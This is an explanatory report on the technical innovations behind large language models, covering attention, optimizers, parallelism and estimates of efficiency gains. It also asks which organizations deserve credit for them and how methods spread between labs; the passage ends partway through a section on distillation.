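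In the earlier attention example, raising e to the three scores gave 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose only two of the three tokens fit in a block.

After the first block: sum = 10.11, output = (7.39, 2.72) / 10.11 = (0.731, 0.269)

After the second: sum = 11.11, output = (0.731, 0.269) × 10.11/11.11 + (1, 1) × 1/11.11 = (0.76, 0.33)

Processing all three tokens at once gives the same answer. The real program also subtracts the largest score so far, which keeps the powers of e from becoming too large to store. When training uses the attention weights again to calculate corrections, the program recomputes them because that is faster than fetching them from main memory. The table shows the effect on attention in a medium-sized GPT-2, including the recomputation.

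| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but finished 5.7 times as fast. The gain for a whole training run is smaller, because attention is only part of the work. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as existing software did, and beat a record for training BERT by 15%. Doubling a text's length still quadruples the arithmetic for attention, but the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the FlashAttention family as competitive in speed with methods that only approximate attention.

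Most of the FlashAttention team was at Stanford, but Atri Rudra was at the University at Buffalo, which shares the credit. They describe computing in blocks and recomputing intermediate results as established techniques. In December 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had shown how to save memory by computing attention without storing the whole table of attention scores. FlashAttention's main advance was to organize the calculation to reduce memory traffic, which saved time as well.

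### DeepSeek's attention methods

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, shrinks the store of keys and values that a model keeps while writing, which FlashAttention does not do. Latent attention stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In DeepSeek-V3, ordinary attention with 128 heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while the latent version stores 576, including 64 for the rotary position signal. Grouped-query attention, a 2023 Google method in which heads share keys and values, is a fairer comparison. It stores 2,048 numbers with eight groups.

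DeepSeek then reduced the number of tokens that each query attends to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the indexer, that scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ wⱼ ReLU(qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, wⱼ is the weight of head j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of them.

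The indexer still has to score every earlier token. This takes little work because the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that it becomes a large share of the total computation in long texts. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone to imitate the weights of full attention, then trained the whole model with token selection switched on.

Other developers have adopted both latent attention and DeepSeek's indexer, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI in its GLM-5.2 model. *LongStraw* (2026) reports that only 21 of GLM-5.2's 78 layers compute a selection, and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. DeepSeek has also changed its own design. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 others read a record of the text compressed 128 to 1.

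### Multi-token prediction

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict only the next token. In April 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, two of whom were also at French universities, added output layers that predict several later tokens as well. This gives the model more to learn from each passage. It can also speed up text generation, because the model can draft several tokens and check them together. DeepSeek-V3 uses a modified version in which each extra prediction builds on the one before.

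### Adam and AdamW

An optimizer is the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The gradient measures how the loss responds to each parameter, but its size varies enormously across a network, so a step that suits one parameter may be far too large for another. Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto addressed this in 2014 with Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out small corrections, the step is:

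change = −learning rate × m / √v

If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.001, m and √v are both 0.001 and their ratio is 1. A gradient that stays at 10 also gives a ratio of 1. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the parameter barely changes.

Developers also shrink the parameters slightly at every step, a technique called weight decay. They used to add this shrinkage to the gradient, so Adam divided it by √v as well, and parameters with large gradients shrank too little. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg separated the shrinkage from the gradient update in 2017. Meta and DeepSeek used the resulting optimizer, AdamW, to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

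### Splitting a model across chips

For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, Adam's two averages alone take about 3.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. That is about 40 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU, so developers have to divide the work among many GPUs.

Google's GPipe (November 2018) places different layers on different chips and cuts each batch into small pieces, so later chips can start before earlier ones have finished the whole batch. Nvidia's Megatron-LM (September 2019) splits the matrices inside a layer so that several chips can compute it together. Microsoft's ZeRO (October 2019) removes duplication when many chips train copies of a model on different text. Each chip normally stores all of Adam's averages, but with ZeRO it stores only a share, and the chips exchange what they need.

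The Llama 3 run combined all three approaches, using Meta's own software for the sharing that ZeRO introduced. *Dion* (2025) reports that Meta split matrices 8 ways, layers 16 ways, and the data and stored parameters 128 ways, for a total of 16,384 GPUs.

Testing such methods takes a lot of hardware, which probably helps explain why companies developed most of them. Barnett estimates that the ZeRO team used chips capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, compared with about 23 trillion for the byte-pair encoding team. But university researchers at Berkeley had access to even more hardware than the ZeRO team when they developed a way to divide one long text among chips.

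### Muon

Many researchers tried to replace Adam, with little success. One problem was that they often compared their methods with a poorly tuned Adam. Muon came out of a contest to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed loss on FineWeb text as fast as possible. Rivals had already tuned the standard optimizer, so a comparison with a poorly tuned one was less likely. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, switched from AdamW to Muon and improved training speed by 35%.

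Adam treats a matrix of parameters as a long list of separate numbers. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. Any update to a matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and a few strong patterns usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. If an update contains patterns with strengths of 10 and 0.1, Muon first scales them to about 1 and 0.01, then applies this formula five times:

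φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The weaker pattern goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The stronger one also ends at about 0.70. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

David Carlson and colleagues had already equalized updates in 2015 using a slower calculation, and Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended the faster one shortly before Muon. *Muon optimizer* lists Bernstein and Newhouse among Jordan's six co-authors. Another co-author, Yuchen Jin, ran larger tests and supplied most of the computing power.

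Jordan did not know whether Muon would work on much larger models. Liu, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Moonshot showed in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that it did once they added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Jordan and co-authors therefore get credit for demonstrating Muon, and Moonshot for scaling it up and deploying it.

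Other Chinese developers also adopted Muon. Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to the project behind PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that latent attention did worse than grouped-query attention when trained with Muon, until the developers applied Muon to each attention head separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan and Moonshot for the optimizer, which DeepSeek used for most of the model, with AdamW for the rest. DeepSeek then also began applying Muon to each head separately, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that this helps.

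How much compute Muon saves is less certain, but half is probably near the upper end. Moonshot's experiments suggested that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. In Jordan's test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 with AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two larger models, and that its advantage grew with batch size.

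Muon also adds computation. Jordan estimated that it would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of the Llama 3 run, but *Dion* argues that existing software repeated much of this work on many chips. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which proposes a way to speed it up, reports that the added work takes 2% to 17% of training time. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to favorable conditions, including small expert matrices and software that happened to store data conveniently. Nvidia has since reported training Kimi K2 with Muon at nearly the same speed as with AdamW.

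Researchers at the Flatiron Institute and New York University improved Muon's core calculation by finding the best formula for each repetition, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Researchers still disagree about why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026), from Oxford, reports that random or even reversed strengths work as well as equal ones.

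AI systems now work on optimizers too. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents carry out about 10,000 training runs in a similar contest. The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps; the human record was 2,990.

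## Which organizations contributed most?

The table lists the organizations that were first, or among the first, to do each stage of the work on the six main innovations.

| Innovation | Idea | Demonstration | Scaling-up | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | University of Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen (attention); Google (a network built from self-attention) | Google | Google, OpenAI | Google, OpenAI |
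| Mixture-of-experts | MIT, University of Toronto | Google, Jagiellonian University | Google | Mistral |
| Scaling laws | Academic theorists in the early 1990s | Baidu; MIT and partners | OpenAI, DeepMind | OpenAI |
| RLHF | UT Austin; INRIA, CNRS and Paris-Sud | OpenAI, DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | DeepMind and Oxford; users of GPT-3 | Google | Google | Users of GPT-3, if using a prompt counts |
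| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepMind, University College London | Stanford and Google; DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Google and OpenAI each appear in nine of the 24 cells, and DeepMind appears in five. Academic researchers contributed to every idea but to none of the deployments. OpenAI has four entries under deployment and none under ideas.

The table leaves out improvements to methods already in use, so DeepSeek doesn't appear, although it redesigned the mixture-of-experts layer and published a recipe for reasoning training that others could follow. Counts of smaller methods include more of this work.

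### Methods in ten large models of 2023

Cottier and colleagues took a list of methods from a 2023 survey of language models and traced each one to its earliest paper. They then checked which of ten models used each method. The ten were the largest models, by training compute, that had public documentation in June 2023.

They found 26 innovations with at least one company behind them, and credited 14 to Google, five to OpenAI and three to Meta. Two of the other four came from DeepMind, one from Zhuiyi Technology, and one from Nvidia and Baidu together, according to the affiliations on the papers. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. For each of these three companies, that is about four models per innovation, so their relative contributions are similar whether we count uses or innovations.

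Google's total depends partly on how many entries the list gives each paper. "Attention Is All You Need" accounts for three of Google's 14 entries: the transformer, its encoder-decoder arrangement and its sine-and-cosine position signal. Two more come from a 2018 paper in which Peter Liu and colleagues at Google trained the decoder alone to predict text. If each paper counts once, Google has 11 of 23 and OpenAI still has five.

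Some of the origins are doubtful. Pre-normalization is credited to Facebook, but a search for its origin turned up several candidates. Instruction tuning is credited to OpenAI for its InstructGPT paper of March 2022, but Google had published FLAN six months earlier. Crediting Google instead would make the score 15 to four. Layer normalization counts as Google's alone because the ranking covers only companies, and Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google as well as at the University of Toronto.

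The choice of models may also favor some companies. Three of the ten came from DeepMind, two from Meta and one from Google. None came from OpenAI, which had published too little about its latest models. If developers prefer their own methods, OpenAI's count of uses is too low. But OpenAI would fall behind Meta without one debatable entry, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary", but Google would still lead after any of these corrections.

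The same study shows that the number of papers an organization publishes is a poor predictor of its influence on language models. Its publication data contain 14,550 papers from Microsoft, 10,094 from Google and 163 from OpenAI. Microsoft produced none of the 26 innovations. Google produced one for every 721 papers and OpenAI one for every 33, though OpenAI was also more selective about what it published.

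### Methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining methods covers newer models and includes universities. It gives the sector and country behind each method but not the organization. The table below assigns each method to the organization mainly responsible for its paper.

| Organization | Methods | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 | Transformer, grouped-query attention, SwiGLU (a feed-forward design), SentencePiece (tokenizing software), memory-saving attention, GPipe |
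| Meta | 6 | CCNet, Llama 3's scaling laws, software for sharing parameters among chips, a rotary setting for long texts, multi-token prediction, 8-bit arithmetic |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Small experts, latent attention, load balancing by bias, its trial of fill-in-the-middle, its version of multi-token prediction |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, an extension of ZeRO that uses ordinary processors, 8-bit training |
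| Nvidia | 3 | Three ways of dividing a model among chips |
| University of Edinburgh | 2 | Byte-pair encoding, RMSNorm |
| Stanford University | 2 | FlashAttention, a technique for scheduling work on a GPU |
| Nine others | 1 each | OpenAI, DeepMind, Zhuiyi, Graphcore, ServiceNow, Sea AI Lab, Berkeley, Freiburg, the DataComp-LM consortium |

Some of these papers were joint work. Meta's 8-bit arithmetic, for example, also involved the University of Washington and Hugging Face.

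Barnett marks seven of the 36 as academic and 29 as industrial. The United States contributed to 24, China to six and the United Kingdom to four. Germany, Canada and Singapore have one each, and France shares one with the United States.

OpenAI's only entry in the catalogue is fill-in-the-middle. The catalogue understates the company's importance because much of OpenAI's contribution was to post-training and scaling up.

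Self-citation inflates some of these counts. All five of DeepSeek's methods come from its own model, and four of the 24 in Llama 3 are Meta's. Without these nine, 27 methods remain. Google still has six, Microsoft and Nvidia have three each, Meta has two and DeepSeek has none. China's only remaining method is rotary embedding. Excluding all nine overcorrects, because other developers have since adopted DeepSeek's small experts and latent attention, but it shows that Google's place in the catalogue does not depend on self-citation.

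Only five methods appear in both models: the transformer from Google, rotary embedding from Zhuiyi, byte-pair encoding from the University of Edinburgh, AdamW from the University of Freiburg, and ZeRO from Microsoft. These organizations are in four countries.

Most of the 36 innovations needed little compute to develop. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they only rearrange a calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. About half could also have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which is relevant to any merger that would close small laboratories.

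Six of the seven academic methods took less than 10²¹ FLOP, while four of DeepSeek's five took more than 8 × 10²². Among methods that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. These figures leave out failed attempts.

### Borrowed code and untested claims

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) measured influence through code, examining 164 designs in Hugging Face's library of reference code for language models. The designs take 288 of their core blocks from other models, 80 of them from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek-V3 is next with 13, followed by a Qwen3 model from Alibaba with 12.

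This is evidence of Meta's importance as a distributor. Llama's design combined methods from earlier papers, including Google's SwiGLU and Zhuiyi's rotary embedding, so developers who copied it also copied other people's inventions. The figures somewhat overstate the copying, because since about 2024 contributors have written the library's new models as edits of old ones.

Türkoğlu also checked how well developers support their claims to have invented something. In a random sample of 40 technical reports, 28 made 73 claims about new designs or training methods. Only 19 of the claims came with a controlled test, in which the developers trained the model with and without the new design or method while keeping its size, data and number of tokens the same. Another 34 came with no comparison. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements, so the exact numbers may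 contain errors.

An untested method may work, but there is reason to doubt it. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 experiment in which Sharan Narang and colleagues tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help.

### Weighing methods by their effect

A count gives SwiGLU the same weight as the transformer. To compare effects, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain:

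gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

Both methods must reach the same performance, usually the same loss. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is a factor of 5.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from all improvements in pretraining. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. They then fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling law in which parameters and text become more effective every year:

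L = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The fit estimates the yearly rates a and b along with the other constants. A positive a means that a billion parameters in 2023 were as effective as a larger number in 2014.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. They extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and got an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers usually quote the figure for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data. Training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, so greater spending on compute contributed more than better methods did.

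The total is very uncertain. Over nine years, halving every 7.5 months compounds to a gain of about 21,600-fold, while halving every 8.4 months, the median in the version of the statistical model that Ho and colleagues prefer, gives only about 7,400-fold. The conference version of their paper puts the halving time anywhere from two to 22 months. They also never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between two language models in their data.

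The fit assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers differ in ways not captured in the data, and that they choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. The fit can therefore fail to separate the effect of time from that of compute. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), developers may differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho accepted that progress might have been as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate and called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

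Ho and colleagues could isolate the gain from only one innovation, the transformer. They estimated it at 7.2-fold, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, or about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

### Rebuilding the gain by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one modern part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

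| Newer method | Compared with | Gain | Origin of the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 | Facebook, on the usual account |
| Adam with weight decay | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 | Amsterdam and Toronto |
| Rotary embedding | Sine-and-cosine positions | 1.44 | Zhuiyi |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, an older function | 1.17 | Google |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 | Edinburgh |

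For the optimizer, the credit goes to the inventors of Adam, because Freiburg's correction to it made a negligible difference in these tests.

These gains do not multiply. When the team replaced the position signal, the normalization, the feed-forward function and the learning-rate schedule all at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the factor of 3.55 predicted from the separate results. A part that seems essential in one design may matter much less in another, so there is no exact way to divide credit among small improvements.

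Unlike the other gains, the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer grew with compute. The team trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the part of the loss that better training can remove. The exponent was −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by about 19% in a transformer and 14% in an LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss, and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach.

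Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer gives a 352-fold gain when its developer divides compute between parameters and text by OpenAI's 2020 rule. Switching to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule multiplies that gain by 3.7. Mixture-of-experts and the small improvements together multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

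Because the gains multiply in this reconstruction, their shares have to come from logarithms. Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, for example, and each is responsible for half of it. The shares here are:

All methods: log₁₀ 3,360 = 3.53

LSTM to transformer: log₁₀ 352 = 2.55, and 2.55 / 3.53 = 72%

Chinchilla rule: log₁₀ 3.7 = 0.57, and 0.57 / 3.53 = 16%

Everything else: log₁₀ 2.6 = 0.41, and 0.41 / 3.53 = 12%

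On these figures, Google's 2017 design produced most of the gain, and a correction from DeepMind produced more than all the remaining methods together. But the 352-fold gain credited to Google belongs to the whole network, including attention, residual connections and layer normalization, which others had invented. The gain also depends on model size, and part of it appeared only when OpenAI and others trained much larger models.

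The 16% partly reflects the error in OpenAI's rule, because it measures how much compute a developer saved by switching from that rule to DeepMind's. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which rule many developers were following.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The transformers in these experiments had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates their curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute.

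A small error in the exponents causes a very large error in the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the formula's other constant fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The total also differs between versions of their paper; the conference abstract gives 6,930-fold.

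The shares varied less than the total across these tests, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in all of them. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two.

The figure for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and used a 2-fold gain from earlier research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, with the advantage still growing. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800-fold, increase the share of mixture-of-experts to 21% and lower the transformer's to 63%. Google would get more credit from this change too, because it made mixture-of-experts work in language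 models.

### Better data

Neither study could measure the effect of better training text. Ho and colleagues could not separate it from better use of the same text, and Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their total because the existing estimates were so uncertain.

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers paired seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public collections of text from the same period. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute, gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold expected if the separate gains multiplied.

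This is consistent with the transformer's large share, because every recipe in the experiment was already a transformer. But it suggests that the counts of methods largely omit a major contribution, the choice of training text. None of the 26 innovations listed by Cottier and colleagues concerns it, and only two of Barnett's 36 do. Credit for better public data would go mostly to groups that rank low or not at all in those counts, such as Common Crawl, Hugging Face and the DataComp-LM consortium.

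The advantage may shrink in larger models, which have more room to learn from mediocre text without losing what they learn from good text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that developers with enough compute do best not to filter the data at all. Even so, Ho wrote in the review for Epoch AI that better data may explain most of the progress researchers had attributed to better algorithms.

### Reasoning training

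The estimates so far cover only pretraining. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg tried to extend the measure to reinforcement learning for reasoning. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point.

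On a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Across several tests and models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the central estimate was about 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. OpenAI would get most of the credit for this gain because it was the first organization known to have scaled up the method.

The comparison is rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and this extra writing accounted for about half of the gain in the Claude models. The benefit varied by subject. It was large in mathematics but close to zero on about a tenth of the tests they examined, including one in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken.

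A 10-fold gain is larger than the 3.7-fold gain for the Chinchilla rule and close to the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for the transformer. But the 10-fold gain is in test scores and the other two are in predicting text, so one can't simply add reasoning training to the 3,360-fold total and work out its share.

### What efficiency leaves out

How much RLHF contributed depends heavily on the measure. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 about 135 times its size. Both were pretrained on the same amount of text, so on this test InstructGPT's extra training helped at least as much as a 135-fold increase in pretraining compute. Measured by the loss on ordinary text, the same training probably had no benefit or did slight harm, because it moves the model away from imitating such text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, accordingly puts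 RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

Compute-equivalent gain is also hard to measure for methods that keep training stable, because it compares two runs that reach the same loss. If a large run breaks down under the older method, it never reaches that loss and the comparison can't be made. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm saved little compute in their small models but makes training more reliable. Reliability matters most in runs that cost millions of dollars, which their experiments could not reproduce.

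Measuring efficiency in FLOP also leaves out time and memory. FlashAttention uses slightly more FLOP than standard attention but is much faster. GPipe, Megatron-LM and ZeRO don't reduce arithmetic either, but developers could not have trained the largest models without methods like these. The measure therefore undervalues the contributions of Nvidia, Microsoft and Stanford, as well as OpenAI's.

### The order of the contributors

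Google has the strongest claim to first place. It leads both counts of methods, though in Barnett's it ties with Meta unless self-citations are excluded. It also designed the network responsible for the largest measured gain. OpenAI has the best claim to second place, but mainly for work that these studies measure badly: training much larger models, training them with human feedback, getting models to reason, and turning the results into products.

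The order after Google and OpenAI depends on what one values. DeepMind contributed to more of the six main innovations than any other company except those two. Meta did the most to spread working designs, and DeepSeek did the most to improve open-weight models after 2023. Universities would rank near the top for ideas but much lower for work that required a large cluster of chips.

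## How do innovations pass between organizations?

OpenAI was among the first to deploy four of the six main innovations, although the ideas behind all four came from elsewhere. Methods reach new organizations through published papers, downloadable models and code, people who change employers, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Most of the early innovations spread through papers, but the leading laboratories now publish much less about how they build their models.

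### Published papers

A competitor can adopt a method from a paper within a year. Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it in the first GPT, released in June 2018. Zhuiyi published rotary embedding in April 2021, and Google used it in PaLM a year later.

Publishing had few drawbacks for companies at the time because few products depended on language models, and it helped them recruit researchers who wanted academic reputations. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the size, number of layers and amount of training text for all eight versions. But in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did disclose that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, though it left out the numbers a competitor would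 need to do the same. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

Google began restricting publication at about the same time. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

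A six-month lead is useful. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer six months ahead needs about 40% less compute than its competitors for the same result.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still describe what their flagship models can do and how they tested them for safety, but not the full designs or training recipes.

### Open weights and technical reports

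Anyone who downloads a model can see how its network is built. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, from seven months earlier. The main differences are that K2 has 384 experts per layer instead of 256, and 64 attention heads instead of 128. DeepSeek later adopted the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had scaled up, so the two competitors improved each other's models without agreeing to cooperate.

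A model's weights do not show how its developer trained it or on what text. Outsiders depend on technical reports for that information, and the reports vary a lot in detail.

| Model | Weights | Training method | Training data | Full training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

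The appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* are unusually detailed. They break down the reinforcement learning questions by type, including 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. They also explain how DeepSeek created tests for 7,655 programming problems it had collected from two competition websites that do not publish their test cases. An earlier model wrote the tests, and DeepSeek used known correct and incorrect solutions to discard the bad ones. The appendices also include the instructions DeepSeek gave to the models that judged answers. A competitor could use these details to rebuild most of the procedure, but not the dataset.

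Moonshot also disclosed a problem with Muon in its report on Kimi K2. Attention scores sometimes grew so large that they could destabilize training, so Moonshot shrank the query and key matrices whenever a score passed a limit. It reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. The Allen Institute goes further by releasing its data and code, so outsiders can repeat a training run with one method changed and see the effect.

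R1 spread quickly because it was released openly. People had downloaded it 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### People who change employers

Experienced researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings cause trouble in a large run. Anthropic's founders brought a lot of this knowledge from OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the scaling-law paper, Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei had worked on both papers and on the first RLHF experiments. Anthropic published tests of a 52-billion-parameter model in December 2021, during its first year. In April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper,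 Anthropic published work on an assistant trained with RLHF.

Founders who came from OpenAI surely benefited from their experience there, but that benefit is hard to separate from the benefit of reading what OpenAI had published. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose founding team did not come from OpenAI, released a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021, about a year after the GPT-3 paper.

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, who went on to a wider range of organizations. All of them had left Google by 2024, and NVIDIA noted that year that most had founded AI companies. The table lists their main moves.

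| Author | Left Google | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, which moved from AI to blockchain software |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
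| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI, then joined Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 and 2026 | Co-founded Character.AI, returned to Google in 2024, then chose OpenAI |

Noam Shazeer, who led the 2017 work on mixture-of-experts, announced on June 17, 2026 that he was moving from Google to OpenAI. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, Reuters, 2026) says that Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion less than two years earlier to bring back Shazeer and a team of researchers. Google then made him a co-lead of Gemini.

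Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, adds that Shazeer will lead OpenAI's research on model architecture. It says he first left Google in 2021 out of frustration that the company would not approve the release of a chatbot called Meena. Google had the technology and the people to build a product like ChatGPT, but its reluctance to release one helped drive some of those people away.

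OpenAI could use the transformer and mixture-of-experts without hiring Shazeer, since Google had published both. Hiring him gave OpenAI his judgment about what to try next. Departing employees cannot legally take trade secrets with them, but they can use their general skills in a new job. California, where both companies are headquartered, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

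### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Researchers at Cornell described an early version in 2006, and Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google gave the method its name in 2015. In its full form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

loss = −Σ p(token) log q(token)

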